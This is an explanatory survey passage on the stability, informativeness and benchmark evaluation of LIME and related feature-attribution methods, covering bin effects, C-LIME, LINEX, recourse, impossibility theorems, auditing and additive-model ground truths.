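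The age coefficient is −0.07 for a patient aged 62.9 and 0.12 for a patient aged 63.1, although their predicted risks differ by only 0.002. Each coefficient correctly compares the patient's age bin with the other three, but a doctor who saw both explanations might conclude that the model treats the two patients in opposite ways.

The Lipschitz score depends heavily on how close the instance is to a boundary. If the jump is 0.19 and the patient is 0.1 from the boundary, the score is 1.9, while at a distance of 0.01 it is 19. If no boundary lies within ε, the limit explanation scores zero. With ten independent, normally distributed features scaled to a standard deviation of 1, about 90% of instances lie within 0.1 of a quartile boundary on at least one feature. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that crossing boundaries could explain the instability that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola observed.

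They also warn that inputs on either side of a bin boundary can get completely different explanations. At the default bandwidth, this is unlikely when only one feature changes bins, because each coefficient depends almost entirely on its own feature's bin. Crossing the age boundary changes the age coefficient but leaves the other nine almost unchanged.

For images, LIME uses patches instead of bins. A small change to an image can change how LIME divides it into patches, so even the features may differ between two nearly identical images.

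### Measuring similarity between text explanations

For text, the result of a stability test can depend on how the researcher compares two explanations. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* by attacking LIME's explanations of DistilBERT, a small language model. The attack replaced words with close alternatives, searching for replacements that changed LIME's explanation as much as possible without changing the predicted class. It succeeded if the similarity between the old and new explanations fell below a threshold.

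They ran separate batches of 50 attacks for each of nine similarity measures. The table gives the success rates for six of these measures at a threshold of 50%, on tweets averaging 11 words and medical symptom descriptions averaging 29. Rank-biased overlap averages the overlap between the two lists at successive depths, and a lower setting gives more weight to the top few words.

| Similarity measure | Tweets | Symptoms |
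|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 100% | 100% |
| Jaccard index | 88% | 98% |
| Spearman's footrule | 83% | 92% |
| Rank-biased overlap, setting 0.5 | 40% | 24% |
| Rank-biased overlap, setting 0.9 | 7% | 8% |
| Jaccard index, weighted | 0% | 2% |

LIME appears extremely unstable when measured with Kendall's tau but almost completely stable when measured with the weighted Jaccard index. Burger and colleagues' formula for Kendall's tau counts the positions at which two lists have different words. If one word moves from the bottom of the list to the top, every other word shifts down and the lists differ at every position. They attribute the 100% success rate mainly to LIME's own sampling noise rather than to the changed words. The weighted Jaccard index is instead too insensitive, since it hardly changes unless the top few words do.

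All of these measures also treat synonyms as unrelated words. In one example, the program changed "vomit" to "puked", and "puked" ranked third in the new explanation, just as "vomit" had in the original. A reader would say the two explanations agree, but the standard measures count one word lost and another gained. The team proposes giving partial credit for synonyms and reports that this gives more accurate estimates of LIME's weakness to such attacks.

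### Versions of LIME that change smoothly

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that C-LIME, a simplified LIME without bins, is stable. C-LIME draws samples from a normal distribution centred on the instance, with the same standard deviation σ for every feature. It weights all samples equally and fits a linear regression with no penalty to the feature values themselves. For the linear pneumonia model, C-LIME's age coefficient converges to 0.01 per year at every age.

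As the number of samples grows, the coefficient of feature j approaches the usual formula for a regression slope with independent features,

cov(a_j, f(a)) / σ²,

where a is a random sample. By a result called Stein's lemma, this equals the average partial derivative of f over the samples when they are normally distributed. C-LIME therefore has the same limit as SmoothGrad. Agarwal and colleagues state this for any function, but it requires a model without jumps. For a decision tree, SmoothGrad returns zero, as integrated gradients does, while C-LIME still detects the jumps.

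The shared limit changes smoothly because nearby instances have nearly the same sampling distribution, and therefore nearly the same averages. If the model's gradient is never longer than G, the explanation changes by at most about 0.8G/σ per unit of distance between the inputs, regardless of the number of features. The paper gives a constant of 0.5 instead of 0.8, but its proof omits a factor of two, and the function |x| reaches 0.8 at zero. A larger σ makes the explanation more stable but also makes it describe a wider neighbourhood.

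They also bounded the number of samples C-LIME needs. For fixed σ and a fixed instance, the bound grows like d log(d)/ε², where ε is now the permitted error. The bound for tabular LIME grows like d⁷ log(d)/ε² with a fixed number of bins and the default bandwidth, which grows with √d. If the bandwidth stays fixed instead, the tabular LIME bound grows exponentially with d. The C-LIME bound contains an unspecified constant, so nobody can use it to choose a number of samples.

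In practice, a few hundred samples were enough for similar inputs to get similar explanations. The team trained small neural networks on simulated data, Polish companies' accounts and online shopping records. For each test instance, they drew ten neighbours and recorded the largest change in the explanation. The average change fell close to zero as they added samples, which suggests that much of the apparent input instability at small sample sizes was sampling noise. SmoothGrad stabilised with fewer samples than C-LIME, but it needs access to the model's gradients.

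None of this makes default tabular LIME stable, because default LIME draws its samples from fixed bins, while C-LIME's sampling distribution moves with the instance. The same difference limits a more general result. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, studied methods that remove some features, keep the instance's exact values for the rest, and combine the model's outputs. If the model's output changes by at most L per unit of distance and removed features take fixed replacement values, then for Shapley and Banzhaf values

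‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ ≤ 2√d · L · ‖x − x′‖.

LIME for images gives Banzhaf values when all samples have equal weight, so the bound applies to that version if the patches stay the same. With 60 patches, the factor 2√d is about 15. Tabular LIME replaces the instance's exact values with random ones from the same bin, for example a 70-year-old's age with another age in that bin, so the bound doesn't rule out the jumps.

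The factor L is a property of the model, so a smoother model should have more stable explanations. Lin and colleagues tested this by training networks with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to lower L. On wine data and handwritten digits, more weight decay made the explanations more stable, including LIME's, with little effect on accuracy. On larger photographs, where they tested other removal methods but not LIME, strong weight decay also reduced accuracy.

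*Locally Invariant Explanations* (Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) changes the fitting step instead. Its method, LINEX, makes two random resamples of the perturbed samples and fits a linear model to each in turn. The explanation is the sum of the two models, and a cap limits the size of each model's coefficients. If the two resamples give estimates of the age coefficient with opposite signs, the models' age coefficients move in opposite directions until both reach the cap, and their sum is zero. If the estimates have the same sign, the sum equals the estimate closer to zero. For example, estimates of 0.12 and 0.08 give 0.08, while 0.05 and −0.02 give zero.

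On the Iris flower data, the average difference between neighbours' explanations was 0.319 with LIME, 0.143 when LIME's explanations were averaged over the two resamples, and 0.044 with LINEX. The surrogate's error was similar for LIME (0.015) and LINEX (0.013). On pictures of clothing, LINEX was also more stable than a LIME variant that uses realistic perturbed samples, but its error was 0.100, compared with 0.001 for the variant.

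LINEX may mainly be suppressing noise. Both resamples come from the same perturbed samples, so with enough perturbed samples the two estimates agree and the rule changes nothing unless the cap is too tight. Shrinking coefficients towards zero also reduces the difference between neighbours' explanations, whether or not the smaller coefficients are correct.

Dhurandhar and colleagues also applied LINEX to a company's fraud detector, and experts found that LINEX's explanations made sense for 913 of 1,000 invoices. Those explanations matched the experts' expectations, but the detector may have learned something else, as the pneumonia model did about asthma.

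### When an explanation should change sharply

Suppose a decision tree predicts a risk of 0.1 for patients with low blood oxygen who are under 63, and 0.4 for those 63 or older. The next birthday raises the predicted risk by 0.3 for a 62-year-old, but further birthdays don't change it for a 63-year-old. An explanation of what small changes would do has to differ sharply between these two patients, and a method that gave them similar explanations would misrepresent the tree.

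Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raise this problem themselves, and their answer depends on what the explanation is for. Someone debugging a model needs to see its erratic behaviour, but someone using the model to learn about the disease may prefer an explanation that leaves out that behaviour and is more stable than the model.

A third purpose is recourse, telling people what they could change to get a better decision. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, proved that recourse can conflict with input stability. They treat an explanation as a vector that gives a direction in which to move the input. An explanation method provides recourse if its explanation points towards a sufficiently better output whenever a person can reach one by moving at most a distance δ. The vector can have any length except zero.

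The proof is easiest to see with the model f(x) = x². Suppose a person with input x wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can change x by at most 2.

- Moving right by 2 raises the output by 4x + 4, which is enough if x is at least −0.75.
- Moving left by 2 raises it by 4 − 4x, which is enough if x is at most 0.75.

Below −0.75 only moving left works, so the explanation must be negative. Above 0.75 it must be positive. An explanation that changes continuously must pass through zero in between, but zero is not allowed there because everyone in that range can reach a better output. So for this model, no method can both change continuously and point everyone who can reach a better output towards one.

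The theorem extends this to many definitions of a better output and to any number of features. In each case, there is a continuous model for which no method can always provide recourse and also change continuously with the input. Some models do allow both. For example, if the goal is to get into a preferred class and the inputs in that class form a convex set, as they do for a linear classifier, the direction to the nearest acceptable input provides recourse and changes continuously.

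Fokkema and colleagues also tested LIME on a program that accepts a profile photo if the person's brightness differs enough from the background's. For one rejected photo, LIME with its usual patches correctly indicated that the background should be darker relative to the person. For another, it assigned zero to every pixel, and SHAP and the gradient methods also failed to identify a useful change. The program squares the difference in brightness, so a photo with no contrast is like x = 0 in the example, because making the background either lighter or darker would help.

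They would put recourse before stability where the two conflict. They also suggest listing every direction that works, since a set of options can change gradually even when the single best option switches. For LIME, the theorem matters only to users who want to act on the coefficients, and a coefficient for "age between 63 and 75" doesn't give them a direction in which to move.

### Similar models

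Default tabular LIME does have a stability guarantee when the model changes and the input stays the same. Because the explanation of a sum is the sum of the explanations, the difference between β^f and β^g is the explanation of the function f − g. If that function is small everywhere, so is its explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg derive the bound

‖β^f − β^g‖ ≤ √(d(9d + 4p²)) · e^(1/(2ν²)) / (p − 1) · max |f − g|,

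where p is the number of bins per feature. With ten features, four bins and the default bandwidth of 2.37, the constant is 14.3. Rounding the model's predictions to three decimals changes no output by more than 0.0005, so the whole coefficient vector moves by at most 0.007.

A single coefficient changes even less. It is the difference between two weighted averages of the model's output. Neither average can change by more than the largest change in the output, so the coefficient changes by at most twice that amount, or 0.001 in this example.

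Both limits depend on the largest difference between the models on any input LIME might sample, including patients who could not exist. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with two logistic regressions, one with coefficients 5, 0, 3 and 1, and the other with 0, 5, 3 and 1. The first two features are always equal in the data, so the models agree on every real input. A method that varies the features independently, as LIME does, still explains the models differently because it queries them on inputs where those two features differ. Lin and colleagues note that earlier researchers exploited this difference between real and sampled inputs to hide models' use of sensitive features from LIME and SHAP.

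Methods can close the gap by drawing the removed features from their distribution given the remaining features, so that every sample is realistic. In the experiment with the two regressions, this made the Shapley values nearly identical. But it also lowers input stability, and L in the earlier bound becomes L + 2BM, where B is the model's largest output and M measures how fast the distribution of the removed features shifts as the remaining ones change. Strongly correlated features can make M very large.

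Realistic sampling can also assign importance to features that a model does not use. If a method gives both regressions the same explanation, readers cannot tell from it that only one of them uses the second feature.

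## Do the guarantees extend to complex models?

Several of LIME's guarantees hold for any model with bounded outputs, including a deep network. The coefficients converge, features the model never uses get a coefficient of zero, and models with nearly equal outputs get nearly equal explanations. Theory provides much less guidance on what a nonzero coefficient reveals about a complex model. Recent theorems suggest that it may reveal very little unless the user already knows the model is simple. However, most of these theorems concern other explanation methods, and LIME's bins affect how far they apply to LIME.

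### Convergence without a readable limit

For any bounded model on tabular data, the limit coefficient for age is the difference between the model's weighted average outputs inside and outside the patient's age bin. For models with a simple structure, Garreau and von Luxburg calculated these averages and related them to the model's own coefficients or splits. For a network with millions of parameters, the only practical way to find the averages is to sample inputs and query the model, as LIME already does.

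A doctor who sees a coefficient of 0.12 for age therefore learns something about two averages. But the doctor wants to know how the model reached its prediction for this patient, and the averages alone aren't enough to determine that because very different models can share them.

### When does an explanation narrow down the model?

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave. The definition starts with a set F of models that the user considers possible, such as all decision trees of depth 3 or less, and then has three steps.

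1. The user sees the prediction for the instance. This leaves F_predict, the models in F that make the same prediction.
2. The user sees the explanation. This leaves F_explain, the models in F_predict that would also receive the same explanation.
3. The explanation is informative if F_explain has a strictly lower Rademacher complexity than F_predict.

Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels. Draw n inputs x_i from the data and give each a label σ_i of +1 or −1 at random. Then find the function in the set that agrees best with the labels, and average its score over many draws:

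R_n(F) = E[ sup over g in F of (1/n) Σ_i σ_i g(x_i) ].

Suppose all outputs lie between −1 and 1. A set containing a single function has complexity 0, because random labels agree with it as often as they disagree. The set of all decision trees has complexity 1, because a deep enough tree can fit any labels.

An explanation can rule out some models and still be uninformative. For a decision tree, a zero gradient rules out only the trees with a split exactly at the instance, and the remaining trees fit random labels just as well. An explanation that only repeats the prediction is also uninformative, although it is perfectly faithful.

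### Which explanations pass

Günther and colleagues apply the definition to gradients, SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals. An anchor is a rule, such as "age over 63 and low blood oxygen", together with its precision, which is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that the model assigns to the same class as the instance. A counterfactual is a changed version of the instance that the model assigns to a different class.

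| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, or any polynomial | linear, or a function with bounded, slowly changing gradients |
| SHAP | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision of 100% | | a tree of any depth |
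| Counterfactual found by local search | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual proven to be the nearest | | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

The proofs of the negative results all use the same idea. A function that fits the random labels can be changed very close to the instance so that it has the required gradient there. The n sampled inputs almost certainly lie outside the changed region, so the function still fits their labels. SHAP values depend on the model's behaviour over a much wider region, but a deep tree can fit the labels with leaves so small that they affect the SHAP values only through a small shift in the mean, which the tree can correct elsewhere.

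SHAP remains uninformative even for a sum of deep trees that each use one feature. This is surprising because SHAP describes such a model correctly at the instance, giving each feature its tree's output minus that tree's mean. But these values don't restrict the model's predictions at other inputs.

One remedy is to restrict the set of possible models. For gradients, the restriction must limit how quickly the slope changes as well as how steep it is. The other remedy is to provide more information. If the provider guarantees that the gradient changes by at most δ per unit of distance within a radius r of the instance, the gradient becomes informative for all differentiable functions with a bounded slope. Similarly, a fully precise anchor and a nearest counterfactual are informative because each guarantees the predicted class throughout a region.

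### What carries over to LIME

Günther and colleagues treat LIME as an approximate gradient. This approximation suits versions of LIME that sample close to the instance and don't bin features, and they expect many of their gradient results to hold for gradients averaged over a small neighbourhood. Default tabular LIME, however, averages over whole bins, so changing the model's shape only near the instance barely changes LIME's coefficients.

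The negative result probably still holds, because their argument for imperfect anchors also works for averages over bins. Suppose a pneumonia model's predicted risks are always strictly between 0 and 1. For any 1,000 other patients and any choice of risk for each, we can build a tree that predicts those risks, agrees with the model on the original patient, and has the same limit explanation. We start with a tree that has the same average output as the model in every combination of bins, then give each chosen patient a tiny leaf with the chosen risk. The leaves barely move LIME's averages, and small changes elsewhere in the tree can cancel the shift.

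Extreme values are exceptions. If the age coefficient is 1, the model must output 1 almost everywhere inside the age bin and 0 almost everywhere outside it. A coefficient of 1 is therefore informative about a tree of any depth, as is a fully precise anchor.

For images, the limit explanation depends only on the model's outputs for the original picture and its masked versions. A picture split into 60 patches has 2⁶⁰ of these, a finite number, so a flexible enough model could change its output on all other photographs without affecting the explanation.

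The positive results carry over less well to binned LIME. A gradient always identifies a linear model once the prediction is known, but binned LIME may not. In the earlier example with five bins, every linear model gets coefficients of zero for an instance in the central bin of each feature, so the coefficients do not rule out any of these models. Guaranteeing local stability does not help either, because binned LIME gives all instances in the same bins the same limit explanation, whether or not the model is smooth. For trees of limited depth, the results for SHAP and anchors suggest that LIME is usually informative, but Günther and colleagues do not prove this.

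### The impossibility theorems for complete methods

Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation reveals anything about the model's other predictions. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask the narrower question of whether a user can tell from an explanation how the model responds when one feature changes slightly. Their theorems apply to methods with two properties.

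- A method is complete if the feature scores add up to the model's output for the instance minus its average output over a baseline, such as the training data.
- A method is linear if, for a model that is a sum of one function per feature, each feature's score is the same as if its function were the whole model.

SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients under mild conditions. Suppose that a user wants to decide between two kinds of model, one in which risk rises with age near the patient and one in which it falls. The user may apply any rule to the scores. Specificity is the rule's chance of being right on the hardest model of one kind, and sensitivity is its chance on the hardest model of the other. The main theorem states that

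specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin flip does equally well, since its specificity and sensitivity are both 0.5. The theorem requires the set of possible models to include simple piecewise linear functions, which neural networks can represent.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove this by fixing the model's behaviour near the instance and changing it elsewhere. If the model uses only age, completeness makes the age score equal to the output at the patient's age minus the average output over the baseline. Changing the output at distant ages changes that average, so the score can take any value while the behaviour near the patient's age stays the same. A model whose output rises with age near the patient's age can therefore get the same score as one whose output falls there.

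The theorem doesn't cover LIME because LIME isn't complete. For the earlier tree that predicts 0.4 for patients over 63 with low oxygen and 0.1 for everyone else, LIME's coefficients add up to 0.20, but the prediction exceeds the tree's average output over LIME's samples by about 0.26. Bilodeau and colleagues also list LIME among the methods that lack the two properties, although they define it without bins or an intercept. Default tabular LIME, however, is linear in their sense when there is no ridge penalty.

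Being outside the theorem does not protect LIME from its conclusion, because the proof needs completeness only to show that distant behaviour can move the score. LIME's bins have the same effect. Consider two models that use only age and predict a risk of 0.17 for everyone outside the bin from 63 to 75. Inside the bin, where the mean age is 69, they predict

- 0.29 + 0.01 × (age − 69) for the first model,
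- 0.29 − 0.01 × (age − 69) for the second.

Both models average 0.29 inside the bin, so both have a limit coefficient of 0.12 for age and zero for everything else. But turning 71 raises a 70-year-old's risk in one model and lowers it in the other. The same construction works for any two kinds of behaviour in a small enough interval around the patient's age. If the set of possible models includes such functions, no rule based on LIME's limit coefficients can distinguish the two behaviours better than a coin flip in the worst case.

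Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model for it. They calculate that about 20,000 queries, only four times LIME's default of 5,000, can show whether a model responds to small changes in ten features. The test never reports a response when there is none, and it detects a response of more than 1% in over 90% of cases. It requires a known limit on how fast the model's output can change, and the number of queries needed generally grows exponentially with the number of features.

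### No explanation fits every neighbourhood

The two age models differ only in how they vary within a bin, which LIME's surrogate cannot represent. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, studied more generally where a simple surrogate can match a complex model. They show that eight popular methods all fit a linear model to the black-box model around the instance. The methods differ in how they alter the input (the neighbourhood) and how they measure the error.

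- SmoothGrad and C-LIME add normal noise to the input. Plain gradients are the limit as SmoothGrad's noise shrinks to zero.
- Integrated gradients scales the whole input towards zero by varying amounts, and gradient × input uses only very slight scaling.
- LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion (which alters one feature at a time) switch features on or off.

C-LIME and the methods that switch features match the model's outputs, while the rest match its gradients.

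The no-free-lunch theorem uses a distance d(f, G) between the black-box model f and a set G of permitted surrogates. Each surrogate has a largest error over all inputs, and d(f, G) is the smallest of these largest errors. However well a surrogate fits in one neighbourhood, there is another in which its largest error is at least d(f, G). This is because every surrogate in G has an error of at least d(f, G) on some input, and the second neighbourhood can be any that contains that input.

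Han and colleagues note that LIME is not true function approximation when the black-box model takes continuous inputs and the surrogate takes 0/1 features. Their result for LIME covers a version that multiplies features by 0 or 1, so it does not describe the default tabular method. But a surrogate based on bins can also be treated as a function of the original inputs that is constant within each combination of bins, and the theorem then applies to it. For the 70-year-old with low oxygen, the surrogate must give the same prediction to a 50-year-old and an 80-year-old who also have low oxygen and match on everything else, since both are outside the patient's age bin. The tree predicts 0.1 for one and 0.4 for the other, so the surrogate is off by at least 0.15 for one of them, whatever its coefficients are.

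The theorem shows that it makes no sense to ask for the best explanation until someone specifies the neighbourhood, which LIME's users rarely do. It doesn't show that the surrogate is poor near the instance. Han and colleagues conclude that two methods can disagree about a prediction while each is accurate in its own neighbourhood.

### Why outsiders cannot easily check

Someone who can query the model can measure a surrogate's error on fresh samples, but a rejected job applicant usually has only a decision and an explanation from the company. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) examines whether many applicants could check the company's explanations by pooling the decisions and explanations they received.

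"Auditing Local Explanations Is Hard" defines a local explanation as a region around the instance and a simple classifier that should match the model in that region. An auditor receives randomly drawn people with their decisions and explanations, and tries to estimate how many of the explanations disagree with the model too often within their regions. The difficulty depends on the locality λ, the smallest share of the population that any region contains. The paper proves that the number of people needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. With far fewer people, most regions contain nobody else from the sample, so the auditor has no other decisions to check the explanation against.

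Small regions may be unavoidable for complex models. In one example, the data lie on three concentric spheres of slightly different sizes, and the model assigns the middle sphere to one class and the inner and outer spheres to the other. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation over a ball around the point either misclassifies at least a sixth of the region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, this limit is less than one billionth of the data.

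They say LIME's explanations have a similar form to those of gradient methods, but LIME doesn't report a region, so an auditor would have to choose one. If the auditor chooses the patient's own combination of bins, the region contains about one in a million patients when the ten features are independent. If the auditor chooses the whole range that LIME samples, the audit needs little data but will often show that the surrogate fits badly. The lower bound also holds only for the worst combination of model and explanations, so some real explanations may be easier to audit.

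Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that an auditor needs more access to the model. Even a successful audit would not be enough to establish trust, because an explanation can match the model in its region and still mislead in other ways.

### Are real models that complicated?

These theorems may be unsurprising. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that nobody should expect a linear explanation to capture a highly nonlinear model. But it also proves that standard attributions fail on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and it proposes scoring groups of features instead.

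A stronger reply is that training does not produce arbitrary functions. Nobody would expect a real pneumonia model to contain 1,000 tiny leaves with unrelated risks. Günther and colleagues accept that explanations can be informative about restricted models, but they want the developer to show that the model is simple or that the explanation is locally stable. They cite work showing that image classifiers can be accurate and still have low curvature, which suggests that models can be made smooth enough. Without such evidence, they find it hard to imagine using current local explanations for high-risk systems or audits under the EU's AI Act.

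Their definition is also strict about what counts as information. Suppose a user learns from LIME that the average risk is 0.12 higher in the patient's age bin than outside it. Most people would then expect a higher risk for the next patient in that bin. Under the definition, this doesn't count as information if, for every possible risk level, at least one permitted tree could assign it to that patient. A definition that weighted models by how likely training is to produce them might give a more favourable result.

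The evidence about average cases is mixed. *XAudit* (2022), which studies how explanations can help auditors examine a model, reports pessimistic worst-case query counts but a significant reduction in the average number of queries in its experiments. Bilodeau and colleagues studied the functions axⁿ − x, where n is at least 2 and a is drawn from a normal distribution. For a suitable baseline, any complete and linear method gets the direction of change at x = 1 wrong for between 25% and 50% of these functions.

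They also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, but not on the images. They used LIME without bins and with samples close to the instance, so its good results do not apply to the default version. Its poor results may partly reflect sampling noise, since they used only 100 samples to score images with hundreds of pixels or more. The results suggest that ordinary training doesn't remove the problem, at least for SHAP and integrated gradients.

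### New theory from 2026

Newer work shows that some guarantees are possible for any black-box model. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) convert the instance into yes-or-no features and look for a linear surrogate that uses at most k of them and exactly reproduces the model's prediction for that instance. They measure error in two ways.

- Fidelity error is the average squared difference between the surrogate and the model over samples near the instance, divided by four.
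- Relevance error is the average squared difference between the model's output for a sample and its output for the instance, also divided by four. It counts only samples to which the surrogate gives the same value as the instance.

Finding the surrogate with the lowest relevance error is computationally intractable for neural networks, but fidelity error is easy to estimate. If σ sets how closely the samples cluster around the instance, then for every such surrogate

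relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × fidelity error.

Each feature keeps its value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)), so all k features keep theirs with probability (1 + e^(−σ))^(−k). In those samples, the surrogate's value equals the model's output for the instance, so the two squared differences are the same. Dividing the fidelity error by this probability gives an upper bound on the relevance error. With five features and σ = 2, the bound is about 1.9 times the fidelity error, so if the fidelity error is 0.02, the relevance error is below 0.04.

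This bound holds for both deep networks and shallow trees, but it is useful only if a short linear surrogate fits well. The bound doesn't cover LIME, whose surrogate need not reproduce the prediction for the instance. In experiments, the new methods consistently had a lower relevance error than LIME, though they were designed for this measure.

In *The Query Channel*, Karakaya and Ercetin (2026) study how many queries are necessary, whereas the convergence theorems give a sufficient number. They treat the explanation as a message and each query as one use of a noisy channel, which can carry only a limited amount of information about which features matter. Identifying k important features out of d takes log₂(d choose k) bits, or about 22 bits for five patches out of 60. If the queries can supply fewer bits than the task requires, no algorithm can reliably find the right features, and the chance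 of an error approaches 1 as the problem grows. Dividing an image into more patches increases the number of bits required. In their experiments, regressions like those in LIME and Kernel SHAP sometimes failed even with query budgets that were sufficient in principle.

For complex models, the limit is not a proven minimum number of queries. Karakaya and Ercetin assume that a correct short list of features exists, and they treat the model's nonlinearity as random noise. They describe the noise assumption as a worst case for how much information a query carries. Queries to a real network may therefore carry more information, so fewer might be enough.

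Two other papers show the limits of stronger guarantees. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) studies sets of features that are sufficient to guarantee a prediction. For neural networks and tree ensembles, finding a minimal set for one prediction is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm is fast in every case, but the corresponding problem for a whole dataset can be solved efficiently. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. The proof relies on there being several similarly accurate models that use different features, so the result matters more for choosing between models than for explaining one fixed model.

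*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) suggests changing how models are trained instead. It argues that although methods applied after training can succeed in principle, they guarantee nothing if the model was not trained to support them.

### Questions without a proof

Several questions about LIME and complex models remain open.

- How much does an explanation reveal? Günther and colleagues' definition gives only a yes or no, and they do not know how smooth a model has to be for an explanation to be useful in practice.
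- Do networks trained on real data meet the conditions under which explanations are informative? A proof would have to cover the training procedure as well as the kinds of function that a network can represent.
- Is binned LIME informative about trees of limited depth, and for which choices of bins? The example with five bins shows that the answer can depend on where the instance falls.
- How much can a user learn from many explanations together? Günther and colleagues argue that any number of uninformative explanations remains uninformative, but they leave open how quickly informative ones add up.
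- How often does LIME give the wrong direction for a typical trained model? The worst-case argument shows that such models exist, but it gives no frequency.

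## What do tests against a known right answer find?

When researchers know how a model works, they can compare LIME's explanation with the correct one. LIME gets nearly perfect scores in some of these tests and comes last in others. Much of the difference comes from the benchmark's definition of a correct explanation and the version of LIME the researchers ran.

### Choosing the right answer

In these tests, researchers build or choose a model whose feature effects they know, run several explanation methods on its predictions, and measure how far each explanation is from the known effects.

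Knowing the effects doesn't settle what a correct explanation is. Take the linear model that adds 0.01 to the predicted risk for each year of age, and a 70-year-old in a population with a mean age of 60. The correct score for age could be

- 0.01, the gradient, which is the change in risk per year;
- 0.70, the contribution, which is the coefficient times the patient's age;
- 0.10, the contribution relative to the average patient, which is what Kernel SHAP returns;
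- 0.12, the difference between the patient's age bin and the other bins, which is what default LIME returns.

All four describe the model accurately, but with several features they can produce different rankings. If a benchmark uses one of them as its ground-truth explanation, methods that compute another will score badly.

### Additive models

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, used contributions as the right answer. Their models are sums of separate effects, each depending on one or a few features, and an effect's contribution is the amount it adds to the output. They generated 2,000 formulas at random from operations such as products, logarithms and sines. The formulas had between 2 and 1,024 features, and some ignored 95% of them. The researchers also used real data to train generalised additive models, which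 add up smooth curves, and neural networks that add up the outputs of smaller networks.

They multiplied each of LIME's coefficients by the feature's value to get that feature's contribution. When an effect involved several features, they compared totals. For example, if age and blood oxygen jointly add 0.3 to the risk and an explainer gives them 0.05 and 0.15, the test compares the sum, 0.2, with 0.3. They measured the difference between the true and estimated contributions by cosine distance, which is 0 if the two lists are proportional and 1 if they are unrelated.

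The table shows average distances on real data. MAPLE fits a linear model to training data that a random forest treats as similar to the instance. Partial dependence averages the model's output over the data at each value of a feature.

| Data | Model | LIME | Kernel SHAP | MAPLE | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | Generalised additive | 0.709 | 0.001 | 0.652 | 0.340 |
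| Boston house prices | Neural network | 0.182 | 0.001 | 0.431 | 0.278 |
| Compas defendants | Generalised additive | 0.781 | 0.000 | 0.863 | 0.821 |
| Compas defendants | Neural network | 0.062 | 0.001 | 0.274 | 0.328 |
| FICO home-equity loans | Generalised additive | 0.949 | 0.003 | 0.962 | 0.795 |
| FICO home-equity loans | Neural network | 0.193 | 0.001 | 0.270 | 0.761 |
| Handwritten digits | Convolutional network | 0.253 | 0.049 | 0.318 | 0.660 |

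SHAP was closest every time. On the random formulas, every method's error grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features in each interaction.

LIME explained 39% of the formulas, compared with 91% for SHAP. It typically failed because it evaluated a formula at a point where it is undefined, for example where it takes the logarithm of a negative number. The formulas LIME could explain tended to be simple, which makes its average error appear to fall as features are added. These failures are weak evidence of how LIME performs on trained models, which usually return an output for any numbers. Carmichael and Scheirer had also switched off LIME's default binning, which keeps every sampled value within the range of the training data, so LIME might have failed less often with its default settings.

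The scoring also favours SHAP. If the features in a group interact only with each other, their Shapley values add up to the group's contribution minus its average. The researchers added the true average back before scoring, so exact Shapley values would have no error on any of these models. They made no such correction for LIME.

Suppose one effect in a model with ten features is x², with x spread evenly between −1 and 1. At x = 1 the contribution is 1. SHAP gives 2/3 because it subtracts the effect's average of 1/3, and adding that back gives exactly 1. With the default bandwidth and no binning, LIME fits a slope of about 0.3, so its estimated contribution is also about 0.3. That slope correctly summarises the curve over LIME's samples, but it is a poor estimate of the contribution.

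The Boston data include a feature based on the proportion of Black residents in each town. LIME captured only this feature's average contribution to the network's predicted prices, and missed how the contribution varied between towns. Its typical error was three times the interquartile range of the true contributions, while SHAP's was about an eighth of that range. An error as large as LIME's could badly mislead someone checking the model for racial discrimination. In LIME's worst explanation of the additive model for the same data, several effects had the wrong sign.

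Carmichael and Scheirer also tested whether explainers that predict the model's output well give more accurate contributions. The rank correlation between the two kinds of accuracy was 1.00 for the Compas network but 0.20 for the additive model of home-equity loans. A close fit to the output is therefore unreliable evidence that the individual contributions are right.

### Transparent classifiers

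Another approach, used in *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth* (Guidotti, 2020), is to generate synthetic classifiers that are transparent by design, so the reason for each decision is known. For tabular data, that reason is the gradient with respect to each feature.

Carmichael and Scheirer criticised Guidotti's use of the gradient as the right answer in an earlier version of their work, *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (2021). A feature's gradient can be negative when its contribution is positive. For x², the contribution at x = −1 is 1, but the gradient is −2. Guidotti's test would therefore mark the sign as wrong for a method that correctly reported the contribution.

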